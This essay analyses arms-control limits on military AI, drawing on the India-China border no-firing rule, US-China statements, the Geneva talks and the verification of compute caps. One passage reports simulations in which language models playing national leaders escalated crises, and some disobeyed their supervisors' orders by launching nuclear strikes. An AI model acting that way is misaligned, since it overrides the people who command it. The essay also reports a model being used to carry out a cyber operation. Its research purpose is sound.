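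Other systems suggest targets or advise commanders, but a person makes the decision. In November 2023 the Israeli military wrote on its website that a system called Habsora ("the Gospel" in Hebrew) was helping it find targets in Gaza quickly. An official at US Central Command told Bloomberg in February 2024 that software from the Pentagon's Maven programme had helped it find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and that people checked the software's suggestions. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command, said AI tools were helping his forces sift through data in seconds during the war with Iran. He said humans would always decide what to shoot.

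The value of that assurance depends on how carefully people check the targets. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by another system, Lavender. The Israeli military disputed the report and said its analysts must examine every target independently. A rule that a human must be "involved" would allow a 20-second check as well as a full examination.

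Armies also use frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts of up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI agents for its work, including military missions. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to target about 30 organisations in a cyber operation, most of which the model carried out itself. A year later the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks. These models are harder to single out than drones because offices can use the same models to draft letters.

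### Nuclear weapons: the 2024 statement

On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as the White House put it. China's summary of the meeting included the same point. Earlier that year an American diplomat had publicly urged China and Russia to make this commitment, which the United States, Britain and France had already made.

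The statement covers only the decision to strike. If a computer misread radar data and produced a false warning of incoming missiles, and a president then ordered a strike, a human would still have made that decision. The American government had gone further on its own in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy, which also kept a human in the loop for actions "critical to informing" the decision.

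Neither country lets the other inspect its nuclear command systems, so neither can check that the other is keeping the commitment. But no leader of either country is known to have wanted a machine to make this decision, so the statement, like the 1996 ban on gunfire, seems to have recorded a restraint that already existed.

### A channel for incidents: September 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI, according to a Chinese foreign ministry statement on gov.cn. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, each government published a list of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, with a meeting due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents.

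The White House listed the same two items, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

Both governments have therefore put the channel in writing, but neither text restricts weapons or their use. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other. A government could also keep quiet about an accident, and the other might never find out.

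According to the Chinese list, the two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". This memorandum may matter more than the AI channel, since military officers would be the first to hear of a clash caused by a faulty drone.

Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report carried by ChinaTechNews.com. Bessent was more ambitious, saying in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command".

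### Major operations: what was agreed in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, cites only that interview for the agreement.

Bessent described the understanding in more than one way. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He later said both sides had agreed that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement.

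These are very different rules. The first would cover a single drone choosing whom to shoot. Under the last, a general could order an offensive and then leave every shot to autonomous drones, because a human had launched the operation. Bessent didn't say what makes an operation major. A patrol clash in the Himalayas would probably fall below any such threshold, even if it killed 20 people.

China's published account doesn't settle the matter. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The article presents this as Xi's own appeal and does not mention military use. China may have agreed to more than it published, or Bessent may have mistaken a general remark for a military commitment.

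Trump's own description was vaguer still. He told NBC that the two leaders favoured at least minimum guardrails but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

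Neither army is known to let software start a war, so the narrow version would change little at present and would be easy to accept. India and China can both quote the same sentence when they accuse each other of shooting, but nobody has published such a sentence from Shenzhen.

### The declaration in Spain

In February 2026, 85 states attended a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain. About 35 of them, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, signed its declaration, but the United States and China did not.

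The declaration sets out 20 principles. It affirms that humans are responsible for weapons that use AI, and calls for clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing of the systems and training for the people who operate them. It also encourages states to share information about how they oversee military AI, but only where this is consistent with national security. The declaration is not binding and does not provide for inspections to check whether states carry out the tests.

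More states had supported the documents from the two earlier summits. About 60 signed a modest "call to action" in The Hague in 2023, including the United States and China but not India. About 60 also endorsed the 2024 document in Seoul, including the United States but not China. Yasmin Afina, a United Nations researcher, told Reuters in A Coruña that some governments were uncomfortable with the more concrete policies in the new text.

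The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a prisoner's dilemma because they want responsible limits on military AI but don't want to restrict themselves while Russia and China move quickly.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The longest-running talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. It has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China and India. They decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision.

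An expert group under the convention spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. Automated Decision Research, a monitoring group with links to the campaign for a treaty, counted more than 70 states that were ready by September 2026 to use the draft as a basis for negotiations (*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Only the parties as a whole could authorise those negotiations, at their review conference in November.

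In October Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant CCW committee, proposed that states negotiate a draft protocol on AI weapons by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of the two years. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on 16 November. A clear majority backed Schialer's proposal to negotiate a binding protocol, but the United States and Russia objected to much of the wording. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened on the last night. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still included a promise to "negotiate" an instrument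 with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three.

The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. According to the legal news service Jurist, they will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the result a significant step forward, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear mandate for a binding treaty.

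Løvold, who favours a treaty, sees the outcome as close to empty, though he may be too pessimistic about the verb. At Russia's urging, the UN General Assembly told a committee in 2019 to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee's work produced a binding treaty in 2024. The more important difference is that the Geneva mandate names only an instrument, not a convention.

Earlier mandates show slow progress. In 2021 the parties asked the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). Over five years, the task has moved from possible measures to a text, which any party can still block.

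### Possession, deployment or an act?

An arms limit can restrict which weapons a state owns, where and when it deploys them, or how it uses them. The no-firing rule restricts use, since patrols at the Line of Actual Control (LAC) keep their rifles but must not fire them.

| Commitment | Who made it | What it limits | Can anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear statement, 2024 | United States and China | An act: leaving the decision to use nuclear weapons to AI | No |
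| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | United States and China | Nothing | Each side can see whether the other attends and answers, but not what it conceals |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | United States and China, by Bessent's account | An act: starting a major operation without a human | No agreed method |
| A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | About 35 states | Deployment, loosely, through voluntary testing and training | Only from what signatories choose to share |
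| Geneva mandate, November 2026 | 128 parties | Nothing yet | Nothing to check yet |

None of the five restricts possession, so every country involved may keep building whatever military AI it likes. The limits on acts also lack the main advantage of the ban on gunfire, which is that violations are easy to detect. Soldiers on both sides of the LAC can hear a shot, but they can't tell from a drone's attack whether a person approved it.

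### Where do the main states stand?

#### The pro-treaty majority

Midway through the review conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Jurist describes the same 98 more cautiously, as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push in Geneva.

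These governments argue that the laws of war were not written with machines that choose targets in mind. A commander must judge whether an attack would cause excessive harm to civilians, which they doubt is possible without knowing what the weapon will hit, or when. Many of them favour the Red Cross's 2021 proposal to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people and to restrict the rest, for example by limiting where and for how long they operate.

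#### Russia

Russia says that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. It also wants any talks to weigh humanitarian concerns against defence needs and to run by consensus, which gives it a veto. Its head of delegation reportedly said in November that Moscow had sent no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

#### The United States

The United States prefers voluntary norms to a treaty. It has long argued that the existing laws of war are adequate and that autonomy can spare civilians by making weapons more accurate. A Pentagon directive of January 2023 allows autonomous weapons but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and senior review of many new systems. The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation.

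The United States has become less supportive of international rules on military AI. In 2023 the Biden administration launched a political declaration on the subject, which nearly 60 states endorsed, though not China or India. The United States voted for the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, but against the one in 2025.

#### India

India took an early interest in the subject, and an Indian diplomat, Amandeep Singh Gill, chaired the Geneva expert group in 2017 and 2018. But India considers a binding treaty premature. It has warned against stigmatising a technology that also has civilian uses, and says the Geneva convention strikes the right balance between military necessity and humanitarian concerns. In December 2023, India, Russia, Belarus and Mali were the only countries to vote against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. India argued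 that the subject should be handled in Geneva.

India says little about its neighbours in its official reasons, but it has hostile borders with two nuclear-armed states, one of which, China, has a stronger technology industry. India also has cause for caution from its experience with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognised as nuclear powers only countries that had tested a bomb before 1967. India first tested one in 1974 and has always called the treaty's rule discriminatory. An early ban on autonomous weapons could leave India in a similar position, facing rivals that had already built theirs.

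#### China

China's statements make its position sound closer to the majority's than it is. In April 2018 it told the Geneva group that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It has also said it would accept a binding agreement once conditions are ripe. In 2021 it urged governments not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. It gives humanitarian reasons and says it wants to prevent an arms race.

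Its definition takes back much of this. In a 2018 paper China listed five basic characteristics of the weapons it had in mind:

- They are lethal.
- No human controls them at any point in their mission.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill regardless of conditions or targets.
- They can learn and expand their abilities beyond what humans expect.

In 2022 China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, with characteristics such as being impossible to switch off, and regulating "acceptable" ones, which stay under human control. Few armies would want a weapon of the banned kind, especially one they could not switch off. The armed robots that China's army has tested in the regions facing India would count as acceptable as long as a soldier could stop them.

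## Could a similar limit on advanced AI in military systems hold?

A soldier who met an armed robot would hear it fire, but he could not tell whether anyone was able to stop it. The rule against gunfire depends on soldiers being able to observe a violation directly, which they could not do for most limits on military AI.

Little published work compares AI agreements with the Himalayan border. Any comparison has to assume that six features of the no-firing rule helped it last, which the record makes plausible but can't prove, and that the same features would help a limit on machines:

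- Everyone nearby notices a breach at once.
- The line between keeping the rule and breaking it is simple.
- Obeying usually costs little, because neither army needs to shoot to hold its ground.
- The rule covers only a narrow strip of land.
- Both sides keep their rifles as insurance.
- Both governments fear the same escalation if shooting starts.

### Four possible limits

Rival states could agree that only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons, or that no weapon may fire autonomously in a defined border zone. They could also keep frontier models out of targeting and command, or cap the computing power used to train any model. The ratings in the table are judgements.

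| Feature | Human decision for nuclear use | No autonomous fire in a border zone | No frontier models in targeting or command | Cap on training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach noticed at once | No | The shot, but not who chose it | No | Large sites only |
| Simple line | For the final order, not for the advice behind it | "Fire" is simple, "autonomous" is not | No | Yes, but the right number changes |
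| Obeying costs little | Yes | Yes, for now | No | No |
| Small area | Few people and systems | Yes | No | No, though few firms make the chips |
| Weapons kept as insurance | Yes | Yes | Partly, since armies can switch the models back on | Partly, since states keep existing models and chips |
| Same escalation feared | Yes | Probably | In part | Disputed |

The nuclear limit does well on every criterion except visibility. Outsiders cannot see whether a person or a computer makes the decision to launch, and they might not learn of a breach until missiles are fired. This matters less than it would for other limits, because a government gains little by secretly giving the decision to a computer. The exception is a government that expects a surprise attack to kill its leaders, which might want retaliation to be automatic.

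The border zone looks most like the Himalayan case, except that a machine's owner can always claim that a human operator fired it, and the other side cannot quickly disprove this. Forbidding machines to fire at all, even under an operator's control, would solve this problem. India and China would give up little by accepting such a ban at the Line of Actual Control (LAC), where nobody may fire anyway, but it would be a larger concession on a border where armies expect to shoot.

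A rule keeping frontier models out of targeting and command would meet almost none of the conditions that have helped the gunfire rule hold. The models are hard to separate from ordinary office software, and an army that gave them up would work more slowly than a rival that didn't.

Governments have some reason to fear these systems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes experiments in which five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or even nuclear actions, though peaceful choices were more common. In a later study of 12 models, some disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes. All these models are now old, and armies mostly use AI to advise commanders rather than replace them,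 so the results are more a warning than a prediction of how military AI will behave.

A cap on training compute has the advantage that it can be stated as a number. But it would restrict civilian companies as well as armies in every country with enough chips, so countries would have to give up far more to obey it than India and China do by holding fire on the border. Rivals also disagree about the danger. Officers on both sides in Ladakh can picture an artillery battle, but one government may see a powerful new model as a threat while another sees it as a source of economic growth.

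### Why rivals refuse inspections

When a breach can't be seen from outside, the usual answer is to send inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states so often refuse them. Arms races are expensive, so two rivals should often both gain from a deal to stop, and each could prove its good faith by letting the other inspect its bases. But inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying, because someone who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack it.

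In their model, one state may arm itself and the other may monitor it. For a deal to hold, the monitoring must be likely enough to catch cheating that it deters it, but must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If the monitoring needed to deter cheating would reveal too much, no deal is possible, even when both states would be better off with one.

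Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. They argue that Iraq had nothing to hide but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the results to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. The limits on battleships needed no inspections because spies could check them.

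The no-firing rule avoids the problem altogether, because nobody has to visit the other side's camp to hear a shot.

Some technologies make the problem worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armies and economies use them. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations looks like one that enriches it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. States have accepted these inspections because nuclear plants are separate from most other military activity and reveal little about it. Ships have many uses, but a warship looks so unlike a cargo ship that rivals could rely on spies instead of inspectors.

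Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are in use everywhere and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Anti-satellite weapons entered this zone in the 1970s, and the United States and the Soviet Union then failed three times to agree on limits. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so the Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans refused, and they also would not accept the security risks of the inspections a ban would have required.

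Drones and cyber weapons are also in the dead zone, and the two scholars expect AI to join them. They suggest that states limit behaviour instead of capabilities, because other states can observe the effects of an action. But under such limits, a victim can respond only after the damage is done.

Their advice supports a rule modelled on the ban on gunfire only if the forbidden act looks different from the permitted one. In a border zone, "no shots by machines" would meet that condition, but "no shots without human approval" would not, because a machine's shot looks the same whether or not a human approved it.

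### Could anyone check a weapon or a data centre?

Inspectors have sometimes solved problems of this sort with an instrument, but no comparable measurement shows what an AI system will do. A 1987 treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside. As Fujimoto and Benz recount, experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons from their warheads.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can't yet verify rules on computing in data centres but could after a few years of serious work, or perhaps one year for a handful of key sites. For weapons with AI, they judge that five years of effort would improve the prospects for verification only from "very limited" to "limited".

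Inspectors could open a weapon and check that its AI has no control over the trigger. CSET's *AI Verification* focuses on whether a system such as a military drone contains AI and which functions that AI could control. But inspectors would also learn about the weapon's design, which an enemy could use to defeat it. The weapon could also pass the inspection and still receive its order to fire from a computer elsewhere. Harack and colleagues think the inspection would still be somewhat useful, because such a weapon has to stay in contact with that computer and an enemy can jam the signal.

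An inspection can also go out of date quickly, because the owner can install a new version of the software the day after the inspector leaves. Researchers have proposed fixes, such as hardware that proves which model a weapon is running, but these are speculative.

A less speculative idea is for each weapon to log its actions. The army would immediately send the other side a short code computed from each log entry. The code would not reveal the entry, but if the army later altered the entry, the two would no longer match. A neutral body could examine the logs months or years afterwards. This might deter a government that cares about its reputation, but it would not help a patrol that has to decide within seconds whether the robot in front of it is about to shoot.

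Data centres are easier to check because they stay in one place and depend on specialised chips. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes devices that tap the network inside an existing data centre. Computers that each side trusts would then repeat some of the declared work to check whether the centre ran what its owner said.

Such a check works only on computers that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of a compute cap into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Tracking new chips is easier because a single company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced ones.

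A site's size can be measured by how many of Nvidia's H100 chips would match its computing power. A site equal to about 10,000 H100s draws ten megawatts and needs cooling towers that look odd on a building of its size. At 1,000, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. At 100, everything fits in a 12-metre shipping container. The 10,000 threshold for spotting a site rests on a single analysis of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones. But on the order of a million of the world's 20 million or so advanced AI chips may have no traceable owner.

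How much this matters depends on where states set the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals to ban training runs above limits that range from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. If each H100 runs at 40 per cent of its peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, a hidden site with 10,000 of them would reach the lowest limit in about three days and the highest in about eight years. Even the shipping container could reach the lowest limit in under ten months. A low cap would therefore be much harder to police than a high one.

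### How long could a cap last?

A rifle is about as dangerous today as it was in 1996, so the time a patrol has to respond to a breach of the no-firing rule has hardly changed. But under a pause in AI development, both countries may keep building data centres while obeying the agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of such a pause, shows how this construction could undermine the deal.

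In the model, two countries agree to stop making their AI more capable. Each receives a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If one cheats and is not discovered in time, it receives 3.2 and its rival, which is still complying, receives 0.6. If the rival discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both receive 1.0. A country gains nothing by cheating once the chance of timely discovery reaches (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 per cent.

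This threshold is surprisingly low, but inspectors have to reach it before the cheat catches up with the frozen leader. If they detect an ongoing breach at an average rate of *m* per month, the chance that they discover it within *w* months is 1 − e<sup>−*mw*</sup>. As computing power grows, *w* shrinks, so *m* has to rise. In this example, inspections are worth paying for only up to a detection rate of 0.056 per month.

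| Months into the pause | Time a secret programme needs to catch up | Detection rate needed per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.032 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.044 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 |

The required rate exceeds the affordable rate after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the deal could last 31.8 months. If it cost twice as much, the deal could not start. Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China pause for five years.

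Gan presents these numbers as an illustration, so month 18.9 is not a date to plan around. The direction of the result is more robust than the date, as long as computing power keeps growing during the pause. The model includes the financial cost of monitoring but not what inspectors might learn, which is Coe and Vaynman's concern. Including this would make the deal harder to sustain.

A treaty also needs terms for ending it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a five-year compute cap, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. A country could leave earlier after "extraordinary events", with four months' notice.

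The notice period for withdrawal is a compromise, because longer notice protects the members who stay but shorter notice lets a member react if a country outside the treaty starts to catch up. Finke chose four months because that was roughly the fastest that anyone had built a frontier data centre. The 1996 border agreement requires six months' notice, but a soldier can break it without building anything first.

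The United States used an exit clause of this sort in 2002 to leave a treaty on missile defence. North Korea used another to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but many governments still don't recognise its withdrawal. None of the treaties in Finke's survey defined when its purpose would be achieved and its limits could end.

### A robot with a rifle at the Line of Actual Control

Suppose a patrol brings a four-legged robot with a rifle on its back into a disputed strip while a small armed drone flies overhead. The 1996 agreement covers more of this scene than one might expect, although its negotiators had neither machine in mind.

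| What happens | Does the 1996 agreement forbid it? |
|---|---|
| The robot fires within two kilometres of the LAC | Yes, under Article VI |
| The robot stands there armed and ready to fire by itself | No |
| The robot blocks, shoves or deafens soldiers | Not under the ban on gunfire, but the general ban on force in Article I covers an attack |
| The armed drone flies within ten kilometres without notice | Yes, under Article V |
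| An unarmed camera drone does the same | Unclear |
| A soldier shoots the drone down within two kilometres | Yes, under Article VI |

Article VI states that "neither side shall open fire". It does not mention soldiers, so a shot from a Chinese robot would count as China opening fire, whether a person or a program chose the target. A government might reply that a malfunction is not an act of its army, and the text doesn't settle whether it is. India blamed a technical fault when one of its drones crashed on the Chinese side in 2017.

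Article V's definition of combat aircraft includes "other armed aircraft", which on a natural reading covers armed drones. The definition also includes reconnaissance aircraft, but unarmed survey aircraft may fly up to the line, and an unarmed drone that films a valley could count as either.

If a drone hovers over a patrol in breach of Article V, the soldiers would breach Article VI by firing at it. Their government can call a flag meeting within 48 hours under the 2005 protocol, but the drone will have left by then. The soldiers could jam the drone or catch it in a net, since neither involves gunfire. In future face-offs, troops might use such methods as they have used clubs, to fight without shooting.

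The largest gap is that the rules allow a robot to face a patrol with a loaded rifle and software deciding whether to fire. Article III lists the heavy arms the two sides meant to limit, and a robot with a rifle is not among them. Soldiers may carry loaded rifles too, but a soldier understands what a shot would mean and can see that the man opposite does as well. A robot has the advantage that it won't panic, but it might mistake a raised stick for a gun, and every robot with the same software could make the same mistake.

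Article VI has two smaller gaps. Its rule on restraint in a face-off applies to "border personnel", so it does not cover robots. The article also does not make clear whether its ban on firing within two kilometres of the line covers a weapon that fires into that zone from five kilometres behind the line.

An amendment could close most of these gaps with three sentences:

- Neither side shall bring an armed uncrewed vehicle or aircraft into the zone, or fire one into it from outside.
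- A shot from a machine counts as a shot by the side that deployed it, whatever the cause.
- If a machine meets the other side's patrol, its operators shall withdraw it, and the patrol shall not attack it.

This wording deliberately omits "autonomous" because a soldier with binoculars can see a rifle on a robot but can't see the robot's software. The sensors that Sidhu and Yuan proposed for one mountain pass might detect the robot, but they could not show who controls it.

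The amendment's zone would still have to be measured from somewhere. The two governments could avoid agreeing on where the Line of Actual Control runs by defining the zone by valleys and landmarks, as their commanders did for the buffer zones after Galwan. The amendment would also not stop a unit from keeping a supply robot and a rifle in the same tent and mounting the rifle on the robot in a minute. Barring all ground robots from the zone would prevent that, but both armies have a use for robots that carry loads at 5,000 metres.

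### Where would the competition go?

Each limit leaves close substitutes for what it forbids, and armies would probably use them. Not all of that use would count as displacement, because armies already use small models and have people approve machine suggestions without any limit in place.

Under the nuclear limit, a president could still order a strike on a computer's recommendation, so AI advice is the obvious substitute for AI control. Similarly, in a border zone, an operator far from the front might approve every shot a machine proposed. Some armies would also switch to machines that harm without shooting, such as the acoustic robot China has tested in Tibet, or to cyber operations against the other side's radios.

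If armies could not use frontier models for targeting or command, they could use last year's best model, which would no longer count as frontier. They could also train smaller models for single tasks, or leave the analysis to a civilian agency that passes its results to the army. A weaker model could be worse for civilians because it may misidentify more targets.

The cap on compute has the best-documented weakness. Finke expects AI to keep improving under such a cap, because developers can still find better data and algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the same point and concludes that a lasting halt would have to cover algorithms and data as well as compute. Governments would then have to police ideas, which are even easier to hide than a shipping container of chips. Better algorithms also reduce the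 computing power that a dangerous model needs, so governments would have to keep lowering the cap toward the level at which detection fails. A state could also avoid training altogether by stealing a rival's finished model.

A limit can still be useful if militaries switch to systems it allows. For example, an operator who approves each shot is slower than a machine that needs no approval, and a few seconds may be enough for someone to notice a mistake. But a smaller model with good data may be nearly as useful as a larger one, in which case limiting the larger one would achieve little.

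### Is a leaky limit worth having?

Supporters of a limit that can be evaded can point out that deterrence doesn't require certain detection. In Gan's example, a 32 per cent chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating. Anyone who cheats also has to keep the project small, disperse the chips and trust everyone involved to keep quiet, which slows the work. A rule makes a breach harder to defend in public too, as the border rule probably did after the shots of September 2020.

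Sceptics think that violations of a limit hurt the side that complies. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the US government is reluctant to confront violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, so it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. On this view, the limit is worse than none, because one side grows complacent while the other arms.

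The limit may also bind one side more than the other, because journalists and company employees are more likely to expose a secret project in an open society. A government that controls its press could probably hide a breach for longer. The 32 per cent figure also holds only if the cheat weighs its chances rationally. A cheat that goes ahead anyway would succeed about two times in three.

Gan's payoffs allow a rough test of the sceptics' case. Suppose a country pays for monitoring at the starting rate, which lowers its payoff by 0.86, and its rival cheats with some fixed probability regardless of the odds. Signing then beats an open race only if that probability is below about 36 per cent. A sceptic would add that 0.6 is a generous payoff for a country whose rival has secretly won. With a lower payoff, the country would need to trust its rival even more.

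The two sides of this argument are partly discussing different limits. If one army hides an armed robot near Pangong Lake, it may win a face-off, but the other army still has its rifles and artillery. A ban on such robots would therefore be fairly safe even if some violations went undetected. Undetected violations of a compute cap are far more dangerous, because a hidden training programme could give one side a lead that the other can't close.

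A wide lead would protect the stronger country, because the weaker one would need longer to catch up by cheating. In Gan's example, a follower with as much computing power as the leader needs 4.4 months to catch up instead of 12. But the weaker country would have to accept a freeze while it was far behind, and India objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty for much the same reason.
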